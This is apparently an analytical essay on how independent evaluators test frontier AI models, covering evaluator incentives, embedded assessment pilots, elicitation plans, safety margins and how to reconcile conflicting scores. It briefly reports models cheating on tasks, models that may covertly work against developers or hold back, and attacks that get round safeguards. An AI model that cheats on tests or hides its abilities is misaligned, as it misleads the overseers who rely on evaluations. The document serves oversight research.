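| A government institute tests the model | Raises or lowers it, depending on which mistakes officials expect blame for | Public money and scarce specialists |
| An outside team works inside the company | Raises it through better access, but may lower it as the team grows close to the staff | Security measures and limits on what the team can publish |

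Developers can arrange the first option quickly. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes how the association's members use outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm their own evaluations, support safety claims or add expertise. Under this approach, the developer decides whether to have an assessment and who does it. An evaluator hired to confirm a result has little reason to spend an extra month trying to overturn it. The arrangement is easier to defend when someone else will repeat the test.

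Without the fee, the evaluator has one less reason to be lenient, but the work still costs money. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* argues that charitable support has been too small and too unpredictable. Free computing from the developer helps, although the developer can withdraw it.

A pooled fund comes closest to the Gujarat reform. Tech Policy Press proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum recruiting the founding members and providing the first money. That might get a fund started soon, but the forum's members include companies whose models the evaluators would test. If those companies also controlled the spending, they would be choosing their evaluators jointly instead of separately. The plants in Gujarat had no say in the choice. They also didn't pay into the fund, because the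 researchers had raised the money, so we can't learn from the experiment how well a fund works when the tested companies supply it. It would be safer to set each developer's contribution by a fixed formula and give the companies no vote on who does the testing.

The clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposes would be independent, which is an advantage over a fund started by the industry. The federation slightly overstates the problem when it says that safety claims rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies select. METR's tests of Chinese models and UK AISI's work are exceptions, although both organisations need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model.

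Random assignment would also need changes. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, as in finance. An AI evaluator has to build scaffolds and learn how the developer's systems work, so an assignment of two or three years makes more sense than a new draw for each model. The pool of evaluators is also small. The AI Evaluator Forum, their main association, has twelve members, and they don't all test for the same dangers. After a fund excludes those with ties to the developer, it may have only one or two candidates for a biology test. Denying the developer a veto matters more than making the choice random.

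Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the Gujarat reform at about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, the benefits at $7,300. Testing an AI model costs far more. Ten specialists paid $400,000 each a year would cost $4 million annually. A leading developer could easily afford that, but many charities could not.

A fund could also pay for a team that works inside the developer. This looks like the best option on the evidence, because the team would have better access without depending on the company for its income. It would still need rules to keep it from growing too close to the developer's staff. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Bazerman and others who think auditors can't stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results suggest that better incentives can overcome much of this bias, but those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, while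 an embedded evaluator may work beside the same engineers for months.

### OpenAI's first embedded assessments

In September 2026 OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside safety assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to fix the problems assessors found before the findings were published. Such a delay is normal for a security flaw, which attackers could use as soon as they read about it. It is harder to justify when the finding is that a model has crossed a capability threshold, because the developer could release the model during the delay.

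The company announced its first four embedded assessors in November. Mowshowitz quotes much of the announcement, and two of the assessors have published their own terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
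| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks; no payment, but OpenAI covers computing |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

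None of this is a full test for dangerous capabilities. METR may run elicitation experiments, but their purpose is to find misbehaviour, not to measure how well a model could help with a weapon. What an evaluation covers can matter as much as who runs it. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy and Technology gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have covered too little to change what employers did.

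Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. Its staff can read the models' unedited reasoning and use some of their own tests. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Because readers will see the refusals, OpenAI has a reason to agree to reasonable requests.

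OpenAI may also ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from the report, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction is serious because an internal model may be more capable than anything on sale, and a public warning would be most useful before its release. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes. If that committee chose the assessors and decided on their access, its role would be much like that of the committees that hire company auditors under Sarbanes-Oxley.

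Apollo Research has similar limits. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Before Apollo can publish something it learned from talking to an employee, it needs formal confirmation from OpenAI or independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and Apollo might be unable to reach a conclusion on its main questions as a result. If the result is inconclusive, readers will at least know why.

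Several researchers had already complained that the programme fell far short of OpenAI's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's, but calls the pilot a first step and plans a more complete assessment in early 2027.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money is some evidence of independence. But for a company that might one day be for sale, a good relationship with a possible buyer could be worth far more than any evaluation fee.

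### AEF-1 and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. METR used it for the Frontier Risk Report, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. The standard requires that the developer have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator disclose potential conflicts of interest. It also includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in.

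The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September with more than 100 signatories, asks developers for more:

- Evaluators have editorial control, are not owned or governed by AI companies, do no other significant business with them, and take no reward that depends on the findings.
- Each company embeds several evaluators with different expertise.
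- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and companies can redact only for a limited time and for a few stated reasons, such as security and privacy.
- Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering result.
- Evaluators have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees.

OpenAI's pilot meets the condition about using several evaluators, and Transluce's refusal of payment fits the first condition. But the pilot provides too little access, and the ban on publishing results about internal models goes beyond the redactions the letter would allow.

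Bak-Coleman, who also criticized evaluators' funders and staff, thinks AEF-1 is too weak. People involved in the forum had responded to his first post by pointing him to the standard, and on 3 December he published a second post on the standard's gaps. The forum does not appear to have replied publicly in the two days since, but the wording of the standard and the September letter answer some of his points.

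Bak-Coleman's first objection is that the checklist question covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", so someone who left the developer last month or is about to join it can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts should cover both recent and upcoming jobs, and METR did disclose its evaluator's job talks with Anthropic. The checklist question still needs rewriting.

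A pending job offer from the developer is a worse conflict of interest than a past job there, because someone hoping to be hired has a reason to please the company now. Evaluators should disclose their staff's past jobs with the developer and take anyone with a pending offer off the evaluation. OpenAI lists "cool off periods" among its rules for embedded assessors, so a developer may be stricter on this point than the evaluators' own standard.

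Bak-Coleman is right that AEF-1 rules out control by the developer under test but not by its rivals, although the evaluator must disclose any shares a rival holds. The September letter is stricter and says AI companies in general should not own or govern embedded evaluators. A small investment, such as the one Anthropic made in Goodfire, would probably still be allowed. Bak-Coleman suggests a useful approach from American heart specialists, who treat a tie to a competing manufacturer as relevant when they write guidelines. A panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. Likewise, an evaluator that a rival part-owns could help look for dangers while somebody else decides whether the model crossed the threshold.

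The standard's general rule requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, and a sister's shares in the developer are plainly one. Bak-Coleman is right, though, that no specific prompt in the checklist would catch an evaluator who gives his shares to his sister and then tests the developer's model. Such an evaluator could answer every question truthfully and still break the standard by keeping quiet about the shares. Adding a question about close relatives would leave him no excuse for not disclosing them.

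His point about future access is the hardest to answer. An evaluator may go easy on a model because it wants to test the next one, and disclosure doesn't help much because nearly every evaluator has the same interest. The letter calls for protection against retaliation, but retaliation would be hard to prove because a developer need not give a reason for not inviting an evaluator back. No rule for evaluators can fix this while developers decide who gets access. In Gujarat the plants could not dismiss their auditors. An AI evaluator would be in a similar position if it had a fixed term of several years and someone other than the developer decided on renewal, or if it had a legal right to access.

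### Questions to ask about an evaluator

1. Who chose the evaluator, and could the developer have rejected it or any of its staff?
2. Who pays for the work, does the fee depend on the result, and how much of the evaluator's income comes from this developer?
3. Who decides whether the evaluator will test the next model?
4. Has anyone on the team worked for the developer or a rival in the past four years, or discussed a job with either?
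5. Do the evaluator's staff, their close relatives, its owners or its donors have a stake in the developer or a rival?
6. Who decided what to test, and what access, time or computing did the evaluator ask for and not get?
7. What can the developer redact, delay or forbid, and can the evaluator tell readers when it does?
8. Will anyone repeat part of the work, and what happens to the evaluator if they find something it missed?

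## Fix the effort and the access before the test

Even an independent evaluator has to decide how hard to push a model and when to stop. If it decides after seeing the scores, everyone with a stake in the result can argue for stopping at the score that suits them, and most will have a plausible technical reason. Testers can prevent much of this by writing down the planned effort, access and scoring rules before the first run.

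Published guidance covers different parts of such a plan. UK AISI's checklist deals with experimental design. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) explain which of a model's failures to fix and when to stop. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) sets out how to record a plan and report departures from it. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers should defend the assumptions behind their tests. Testers need to combine these, because a team could follow *PREP-Eval* carefully and still register a weak test.

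### The attacker and the budget

The plan should first describe the person or group that the capability threshold concerns. UK AISI distinguishes attackers by their technical skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their computing power. The plan should cover all three, because a biologist who can't program and a programmer who knows no biology would get different results from the same model.

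The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI shows how specific a description of effort and access can be. Its text, in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, describes one kind of outside threat as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, and who already have the infrastructure for an attack but no access to the target. The code uses this description to set how well developers must protect their models from theft, but the same description would work equally well in the plan for a hacking test.

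If the concern is harm that a model might do on its own, there is no attacker for the plan to describe. The plan can still commit the developer to the strongest elicitation its own staff can manage, and allow a wider margin for error.

Testers then turn the attacker's resources into a budget of tokens, time and skill. The example protocol that METR (2024) published with its guidelines sets the computing budget for each task at no less than twice the cost of the human labour it would take. If an expert would need 20 hours at $100 an hour, the labour costs $2,000 and the model should get at least $4,000 of computing. Even with a limit of 50 million tokens, UK AISI's attempts cost no more than $60 each, far below METR's minimum for a task of this length.

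Labour is harder to match. Ten attackers working for four months put in 40 person-months. METR designed its protocol for a small team working for about a month. A team of five would put in five person-months, an eighth as much. The testers may know the model better and work faster, but they are unlikely to make up the whole difference.

### Techniques and development tasks

The plan should list the techniques the testers will try. METR's minimum includes basic fine-tuning so that the model follows instructions and uses tools properly. The model must also be able to reason step by step, use a command line and see the output, and keep track of tasks too long to fit into the text it can process at once. If the model or scaffold has several versions, testers should use the one that performs best. UK AISI adds a baseline score to compare the techniques with, and a small pilot study to find problems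 early. Its researchers also report techniques that did not work, which saves colleagues from repeating them and shows readers how much the team tried.

Testers usually improve a scaffold by running the model on some tasks, studying its failures and changing the software. If they do this on the tasks they will use for the final score, they may build in hints that help only with those tasks. METR therefore keeps a set of development tasks separate from the final ones. It suggests using its public tasks for development and its unpublished tasks for the final test.

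If a model solves 80% of the development tasks but only 50% of equally hard final tasks, its scaffold probably fits the development tasks too closely. This can lead evaluators to underestimate a danger as well as overestimate it, because special instructions in the scaffold may hurt the model's performance on new tasks. METR recommends also trying a less closely fitted scaffold to check whether the special instructions are lowering the final score.

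### When to stop

METR's stopping rule depends on why the model is still failing, not on its score. The guidelines sort failures into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a small fix would work on almost any task | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix it and rerun, or count the attempt as a success |
| Trade-off: a fix would help on some tasks and might hurt on others | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it, or leave it if the testers already worked on it during development |
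| Real: there is no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Leave it as a failure |

On the development tasks, testers fix every spurious failure. They then make a good-faith effort to fix the other failures until they have dealt with all the major types, or with the five most important if new types keep appearing. Finally, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically.

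This rule is better than stopping at a convenient score, but someone has to decide which failures are real limitations, and a developer gains by calling a bug a real limitation. METR proposes a written explanation of every failed attempt, which an outsider can check against the transcript. It also allows evaluators to count a spurious failure as a success, which seems too generous for refusals, since a model that refuses a task might also be unable to do it. Rerunning the task on a version without refusals would show whether the model can do it.

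METR called its advice "informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way. A team can check the procedure with little effort by applying it to a familiar model, whose score it can predict, and to a password-locked model with a known hidden ability. The protocol is from 2024, and current models far exceed the only safe level it suggests, a time horizon below one hour. The procedure has lasted better than that threshold, and in July 2026 NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, still referred people who test agents to METR's protocol.

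The plan also needs a rule for results too uncertain to place the model above or below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50% and a model solves 45 of 100 tasks. If the attempts are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 55%, so the true rate could be above the threshold. Under METR's protocol, testers run all the tasks again until the whole interval is below the threshold, or treat the model as above it. If the model kept solving 45%, four runs of the set would narrow the interval to between 40.1% and 49.9%. That would still not quite be enough, because checking repeatedly makes it more likely that the interval will fall below the threshold by luck, and testers have to correct for this. More runs also can't show whether the tasks resemble real attacks.

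### Scoring and the safety margin

The scoring rule should state how many attempts the model gets and whether the attacker could recognise a successful one. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* says that pass@k is the main statistic UK AISI reports from its pre-release tests, and warns that software bugs and under-elicitation can distort it.

Testers should also decide beforehand how to score cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was either 11 hours or more than 270, depending on how its cheating was scored. CAISI recommends using AI tools to read transcripts for cheating, because spot checks may miss rare cases. Testers also need a rule for memorised answers. METR asks for specific evidence, such as long verbatim quotations from a published solution, before testers exclude a task on which the model did well. Otherwise, a developer could dismiss any worrying success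 as memorisation.

The safety margin allows for what the testers missed and for improvements that will come after the test. If S is the score, M the margin and T the threshold, the developer treats the model as over the threshold when

S + M ≥ T.

One way to choose the margin M is to look at how much earlier models' scores rose after the original test. METR suggests having another team try to improve on the original result, and later comparing the model's actual performance with the forecast. Suppose another team raised the scores of a developer's last four models by 3, 5, 6 and 8 points within six months. The average gain is 5.5 points, but a margin of that size would have been too small for two of the four models, so a cautious developer would use 8.

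The margin has to last until the next test. Six months is a reasonable period for a model that stays on the developer's servers, and the European code generally requires an updated report on a developer's most capable models at least that often. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't withdraw the model after a bad retest, so the margin has to cover years of improvement by other people. The margin should also be larger when the testers do less. Otherwise a developer could save money with a light test and add the same 8 points as one that tested thoroughly.

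### Registering the plan

PREP-Eval divides a test into six phases: goals, design, plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. At the end of the planning phase, testers submit the plan to a repository that records the date. They can still change the plan if a pilot reveals a problem, as long as they document the change. When they finish, they add a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

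The registration can be private, which suits a test for dangerous capabilities because attackers might learn what to try from a public plan. But a dishonest team could run the test first and register the plan afterwards. Carro and colleagues think outside feedback on the plan discourages this, because if a reviewer asks for even a small change, the team can't use its finished results as they stand.

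PREP-Eval has little track record so far. Carro and colleagues demonstrate it on six cases, but five are existing studies that they fitted to the protocol and the sixth is hypothetical. They aim it mainly at small and medium-sized teams. They also report that UK AISI, a major tester of dangerous capabilities, already registers its plans beforehand and has found that this speeds up its work.

Registration seems to have reduced selective reporting in medicine, but a registered plan can still be weak, so someone without a stake in the launch should review the planned effort before the test starts. For a danger test, the plan should set a minimum effort that testers may exceed. They should report results from any extra effort separately and count them against the threshold only if the named attacker could have made the same effort. This also stops an evaluator that wants a striking result from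 adding techniques until it gets one.

*Declare and Justify* would put more pressure on the developer. The developer would publish the assumptions behind the test, for example that the developer considered all the relevant threats, that a model which fails the substitute task would fail the harmful one, and that the elicitation was adequate. Outside experts would then review the reasons for each assumption, and development would stop if the reasons were inadequate.

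The list of assumptions would help any reviewer see where the argument is weakest. The automatic stop is a much larger step. Barnett and Thiergart believe nobody can yet justify the elicitation assumption for harm that a model does on its own, so a regulator who applied their rule strictly would probably have to halt most frontier development. People who already favour a halt may welcome that, but a regulator who doesn't want one could still require the list and respond to a weak justification with a wider margin or more testing.

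### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests whether a model can break into company networks, and sets its capability threshold at success on 50% of the final tasks. In this invented example, the model scores 30% with good prompts, 45% once it has tools, 55% with a scaffold and 62% after further training. The testers have made enough attempts that random variation is negligible.

| Score | Effort so far | Who would like to stop here |
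|---|---|---|
| 30% | Prompts | A developer in a hurry |
| 45% | Tools added | A developer that wants to show some effort and stay below the threshold; an evaluator that wants another invitation; officials whom people blame mainly for delay |
| 55% | Scaffold added | An evaluator with little money that wants to show the model is dangerous |
| 62% | Further training added | An evaluator that wants the most striking result; officials whom people blame mainly for harm; the developer's sales staff |

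All of them can defend their choice. The developer can say that ordinary criminals don't build custom scaffolds. The evaluator can reply that some do, and that a hostile state would retrain the model if it stole the weights. Nobody can resolve this from the scores, because the disagreement is about which attacker matters.

A plan written before the test settles which score counts. Suppose the plan names a criminal group of five programmers who have three months and reach the model over the internet. They can write a scaffold, but they can't retrain the model, because the weights stay on the developer's servers and the developer doesn't offer fine-tuning to customers. The 55% score then counts, and it puts the model over the threshold even without a margin. The testers report the 62% separately, as an estimate of what someone could do with stolen weights.

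If the plan instead names people who can use ordinary tools but can't write a scaffold, the 45% score counts. Adding the 8-point margin from the developer's earlier models brings the total to 53%, which is still over the threshold, but a 3-point margin would bring it to only 48%, and the model would pass. A developer that has already seen the 45% will find good arguments for 3 points, so it must choose the margin before the test.

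For a novice who only types in prompts, the relevant score is 30%, or 38% with the margin. That 8-point margin may be far too small, because if somebody publishes the scaffold, a novice could download it and score 55%, a gain of 25 points. A test plan for novices should therefore include, from the start, the tools they are likely to be able to download before the next test.

After seeing the 55% result, the developer may still object that the scaffold was unrealistic, and it could be right. According to METR's protocol, the proper response to a worrying early result is often to pause and build better tests before paying for expensive safeguards. METR also warns that a developer in this position faces intense pressure to design new tests that produce the result it wants. So an outsider should approve the new test, and the original result should stand until that test is complete.

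### Access that limits effort

An outside evaluator can use only the techniques that its access allows. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this access into model access, information about the model, and time.

They describe three depths of access to the model. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the answers. They may also get a version that doesn't refuse requests and see the model's visible reasoning. With grey-box access, they can also fine-tune the model on their own data and see some of its internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. With white-box access, they can examine and change all of its internal state and choose how fine-tuning rewards it.

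| What the evaluator lacks | Effect on the test |
|---|---|
| A version without refusals | It may mistake a refusal for an inability |
| Visible reasoning | It can't easily tell why the model failed, or whether it held back |
| Fine-tuning | It can't measure what an attacker could do by retraining the model |
| Details of the developer's own scaffold | It may test with a weaker scaffold than customers have |
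| Time | It has to rely on existing tests and can't build a scaffold or repeat failed runs |

In the worked example, an evaluator without fine-tuning could never reach the 62%, and one with only a week might not get past 45%. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Sonnet 4.5. Under the European code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.

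Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three levels. AL1 gives black-box access and minimal information, AL2 grey-box access and substantial information, and AL3 white-box access and comprehensive information. They suggest AL1 for a minor update or a model that poses little risk, AL2 for a large improvement in ability, and AL3 for a step change or when the decision to release depends on the result.

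Evaluators and developers can use the levels to describe an agreement briefly, but they shouldn't treat AL1 as enough for a full danger test. The code lists fine-tuning among its examples of good elicitation, and AL1 access doesn't allow it. The most important gains may not require AL3, though. An evaluator with a month of time, fine-tuning access and a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests could use nearly all the techniques in an ordinary elicitation plan.

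Developers have real reasons to limit access. An evaluator could leak trade secrets, and testers who see the model's word probabilities might work out its size and design. Charnock and colleagues think developers can mostly control these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, having evaluators work on site, and using accounts that expire. A long test has a different drawback, which is that the developer may keep training the model during the 20 days and release a version the evaluator didn't test. The plan should name the version being tested and require the evaluator to rerun some tasks on the final one.

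If the developer refuses a kind of access, the evaluator should record the refusal in the plan and widen the margin to account for it. The wider margin makes the model more likely to count as over the threshold, which gives the developer a reason to grant the access.

### Results before and after safeguards

Testers should report a model's score with and without its safeguards. The score without safeguards shows what the model can do, while the score with them shows what an ordinary user can get it to do today. Suppose the model in the example scores 62% without safeguards and 4% with them. Someone who sees only the 4% may think the model is bad at hacking. If an attacker finds a way round the filters, the risk could rise towards the level that the 62% represents.

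Someone who sees only the 62% would overestimate the present danger from a model with good safeguards. They also couldn't tell whether the safeguards were worth the burden they put on users.

Developers should compare the model's score without safeguards to the threshold. They use the threshold to decide whether the model needs safeguards, so it would be circular to let the model pass because safeguards had lowered its score. The score with safeguards helps them decide next whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model. That score also depends on effort, since an hour of trying to get round the filters shows very little about how well they work. The plan therefore needs a separate budget for attacking the safeguards.

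### What current rules require

The European code comes closest to requiring such a plan. Its signatories must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and use elicitation methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". These methods must at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misuse actors, and the tools and scaffolds the model will probably have when it is used. Signatories must also give their testing teams enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering help to fix bugs and refusals that lower the score.

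Before release, the developer normally has to send the EU's AI Office a report describing how it elicited the model's abilities. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's work from each relevant test and compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model fully elicited. This lets officials judge the developer's effort, which they can't do from a score alone. But the code lets the developer choose the token budget and the size of the margin, and it doesn't require developers to register a test plan before the first run. Officials may therefore see a plausible description of the effort without being able to tell whether the developer chose that level of effort after seeing the results.

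The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, so a developer may comply by other means. The act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Developers' own policies vary much more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria. The table lists some of the scores next to the code's requirements.

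| Subject | European code | Scores of the twelve policies in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation that matches the attacker | Required | OpenAI 90%; Anthropic and Microsoft 75%; five developers 0% |
| How often to test | Before release, and at points that the developer must justify | Anthropic 100%; Naver 90%; seven developers 10% or less |
| Improvements after training | The safety margin must allow for them | Anthropic and Microsoft highest, at 50% |
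| Outsiders' freedom to publish | For tests of released models, a delay of at most 30 business days except in exceptional cases | No commitment from any developer to leave outside findings alone |

Eight of the twelve developers scored 10% or less for setting measurable thresholds, and most relied on vague terms such as "meaningful uplift". A stopping rule helps little with such a threshold, because nobody can say whether a score of 55% counts as meaningful uplift. Before testing begins, the developer should define the threshold as a score or a list of required findings.

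Some of these scores are out of date. OpenAI's 90% probably still applies, because its April 2025 framework was still its newest published version in late 2026. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its 2025 scores, including the 100% for how often it tests, apply to an older version. The new version still refers to realistic attackers.

Stelling and colleagues rated written commitments, but a developer may test better or worse than its policy requires. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) instead compares what eight developers reported about particular models with the European code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it credits Anthropic with flexible token limits in hacking tests and with reporting pass@5 results in some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such reports are better evidence of effort than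 a policy is, but they can't show whether the developer chose five attempts before or after it saw the scores.

### Money, delay and accidents

METR designed its protocol to cost a few million dollars and take about a month. A leading developer can spare the money more easily than the time, but it can save some of that time by building the tasks and scaffold on the previous model, so that testers have working tools when the new one arrives. The European code also lets a developer skip parts of the process for a model that is no more capable or dangerous than one it has already assessed in full.

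More effort also makes the test more dangerous. A model that doesn't refuse requests and has extra hacking training, a good scaffold and a large token budget is close to what an attacker would want. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face began in a hacking test. On 1 October, UK AISI announced security changes to its own tests and said more work remained.

The plan should therefore specify how the testers will isolate the model, who may stop a run and when they will delete a retrained version. If testers cut off the internet, a model that needs to look something up will perform worse than it would for a real attacker. METR counts a failure as spurious if unintended restrictions caused it. When testers restrict the model deliberately for safety, they can supply copies of the web pages or software it is likely to need, and widen the margin to account for whatever they can't supply.

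Testers can often avoid the most expensive and hazardous work by stopping once the score for the named attacker passes the threshold, because more effort could only confirm the result. In the worked example, they could stop at 55% without creating the retrained version. They would need to continue only if they had to know what a thief could do with the weights, or if the model might also reach a higher threshold that requires stronger safeguards.

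## Settle results that disagree

Two parties can each follow a registered plan and still report different scores for the same model. Almost everyone in capability testing has some reason to want a high or low score, so asking who had one, as readers often do straight away, seldom settles the disagreement. The parties should first compare the model version, the task subset, the tools, the token budget, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the threshold, in that order. They can then ask who gained from a particular choice, such as a limit of 2 million tokens, and whoever made that choice can explain it.

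### Compare the tests before the motives

The order matters because an early difference can make the later ones irrelevant. If the parties tested different versions of the model, both scores may be right and there is nothing to settle. The threshold comes last because two parties can agree on every score and still disagree about whether the scores are high enough to act on.

| Compare | What to find out | How to check |
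|---|---|---|
| Model version | Did both parties test the same version, with the same safeguards and refusals? | Run both tests on one named version |
| Task subset | Did they use the same tasks? | Recalculate both scores on the tasks they share |
| Tools | Did the model have the same scaffold, software and internet access? | Rerun the model with the other party's scaffold |
| Token budget | When did each party cut the model off? | Count the successes that came within the smaller budget |
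| Attempts | How many tries did the model get, and did it learn which had worked? | Recalculate both scores for the same number of attempts |
| Scoring rule | What counted as a success, and what happened to cheating, refusals and missing answers? | Score both sets of transcripts by both rules |
| Threshold | What result would each party have treated as dangerous? | Put both thresholds in writing, with their margins |

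Only differences in model version or tools always require new runs. If the parties recorded whether each attempt at each task succeeded and how many tokens it used, they can check most of the other differences in a spreadsheet. The check on token budgets is approximate, because a model that is told it has plenty of tokens may work at a different pace. To compare scoring rules, the parties need the transcripts. A developer that doesn't want to hand over transcripts of dangerous work can let the evaluator read them at the developer's offices.

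Some gaps between results are due to chance. Suppose one party's model solves 45 of 100 tasks and the other's solves 52 of 100 different tasks of the same kind. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, so chance alone could explain the 7-point gap. If both parties used the same 100 tasks, they should compare the results task by task, which can detect smaller real differences.

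When several settings differ at once, the parties may not be able to attribute a definite share of the gap to each setting. For example, a developer might report a score of 20% and an outside evaluator 60% for the same model on the same tasks. The evaluator used a better scaffold and allowed ten attempts instead of one. The parties would then test the better scaffold with one attempt and the developer's scaffold with ten.

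| | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's scaffold | 20% | 30% |
| Evaluator's scaffold | 35% | 60% |

The better scaffold adds 15 points with one attempt and 30 points with ten. The developer could truthfully attribute 15 points of the 40-point gap to the scaffold, and the evaluator could truthfully attribute 30. They don't need to agree, because the release decision depends on which of the four scores fits the attacker in the plan. An attacker who can build the scaffold gets 60% if they can recognise a successful attempt, but only about 35% if they can't.

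The developer may have to decide about a release before the disagreement is settled. Until then, the higher score should stand in a test for dangerous capabilities, as long as someone has read the transcripts of the successful attempts and ruled out cheating. A success is stronger evidence that the model has a capability than a failure is that it lacks one. This rule also gives the developer a reason to help explain the gap quickly.

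### Meta's hacking tests

In 2024 Meta published a set of hacking tests called CyberSecEval 2. In some of them, a model had to find an input that would exploit a flaw in a short program. Project Zero, a security research team at Google, reran two groups of these tests that June. It gave the models a debugger, a tool for reading source code and a Python interpreter, and allowed up to 20 attempts. The best score rose from 5% to 100% on one group and from 24% to 76% on the other.

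Comparing the model versions already helps here. Project Zero ran models from OpenAI and Google, so the 100% was not a new score for Meta's model, but it showed that a very low score on Meta's version of the test was weak evidence that any model lacked the skill. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, by Stein-Perlman, says that Meta's model was not dangerous but that Meta was wrong to think its tests had ruled the danger out.

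The tools and the repeated attempts explain most of the remaining difference between the results. Both were realistic, because any competent attacker has a debugger and can see which attempt worked when the program crashes. The higher score was clearly the better measure for that kind of attacker, but it did not mean that the models could break into real systems, because the test programs were short and artificial.

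Meta gained from the low score, which made its models look safer to release. Google competes with Meta and was showing off a new method, so it gained from the high one. The debugger and the 20 attempts are much more helpful in deciding which score to believe than either company's interest.

### Anthropic and METR on RE-Bench

In early 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 on part of the RE-Bench set of AI research tasks. METR had already obtained 0.51 on the same tasks with an earlier model, Sonnet 3.6 (an informal name for an update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Taken at face value, these scores would make the newer model less than half as good as the older one.

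The two figures concern different models, so they can't be compared directly, but Stein-Perlman also gives Anthropic's own score for Sonnet 3.6, which was 0.21. Replacing the older model with the newer one in Anthropic's test therefore raised the score by 0.03. Moving the older model from Anthropic's test to METR's raised it by 0.30, ten times as much.

Anthropic and METR used the same tasks, which leaves the tools, the token budget, the number of attempts and the scoring as possible causes of the gap between their results. The number of attempts is the most likely cause, because Anthropic gave the model only one try at its AI research tasks. When Google DeepMind rescored Gemini 2.5 Pro on RE-Bench to allow for several attempts, the score rose by almost 0.6, about twice the gap between Anthropic and METR. A difference in attempts could therefore account for the whole gap even if both scaffolds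 were equally good, though Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse in general. Anthropic did not explain what differed, although it could have listed its settings in one paragraph.

Anthropic gained from the lower score because the test measured dangerous capabilities. But the score could also have embarrassed the company, because a reader who saw both figures might have concluded that its new model was less capable than an earlier one.

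### o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI gained from the higher of two conflicting scores for its model o3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and said the model had solved more than 25% of the problems, at a time when no other model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI, the research group that built FrontierMath, tested o3 after its release in April 2025 and got about 10%.

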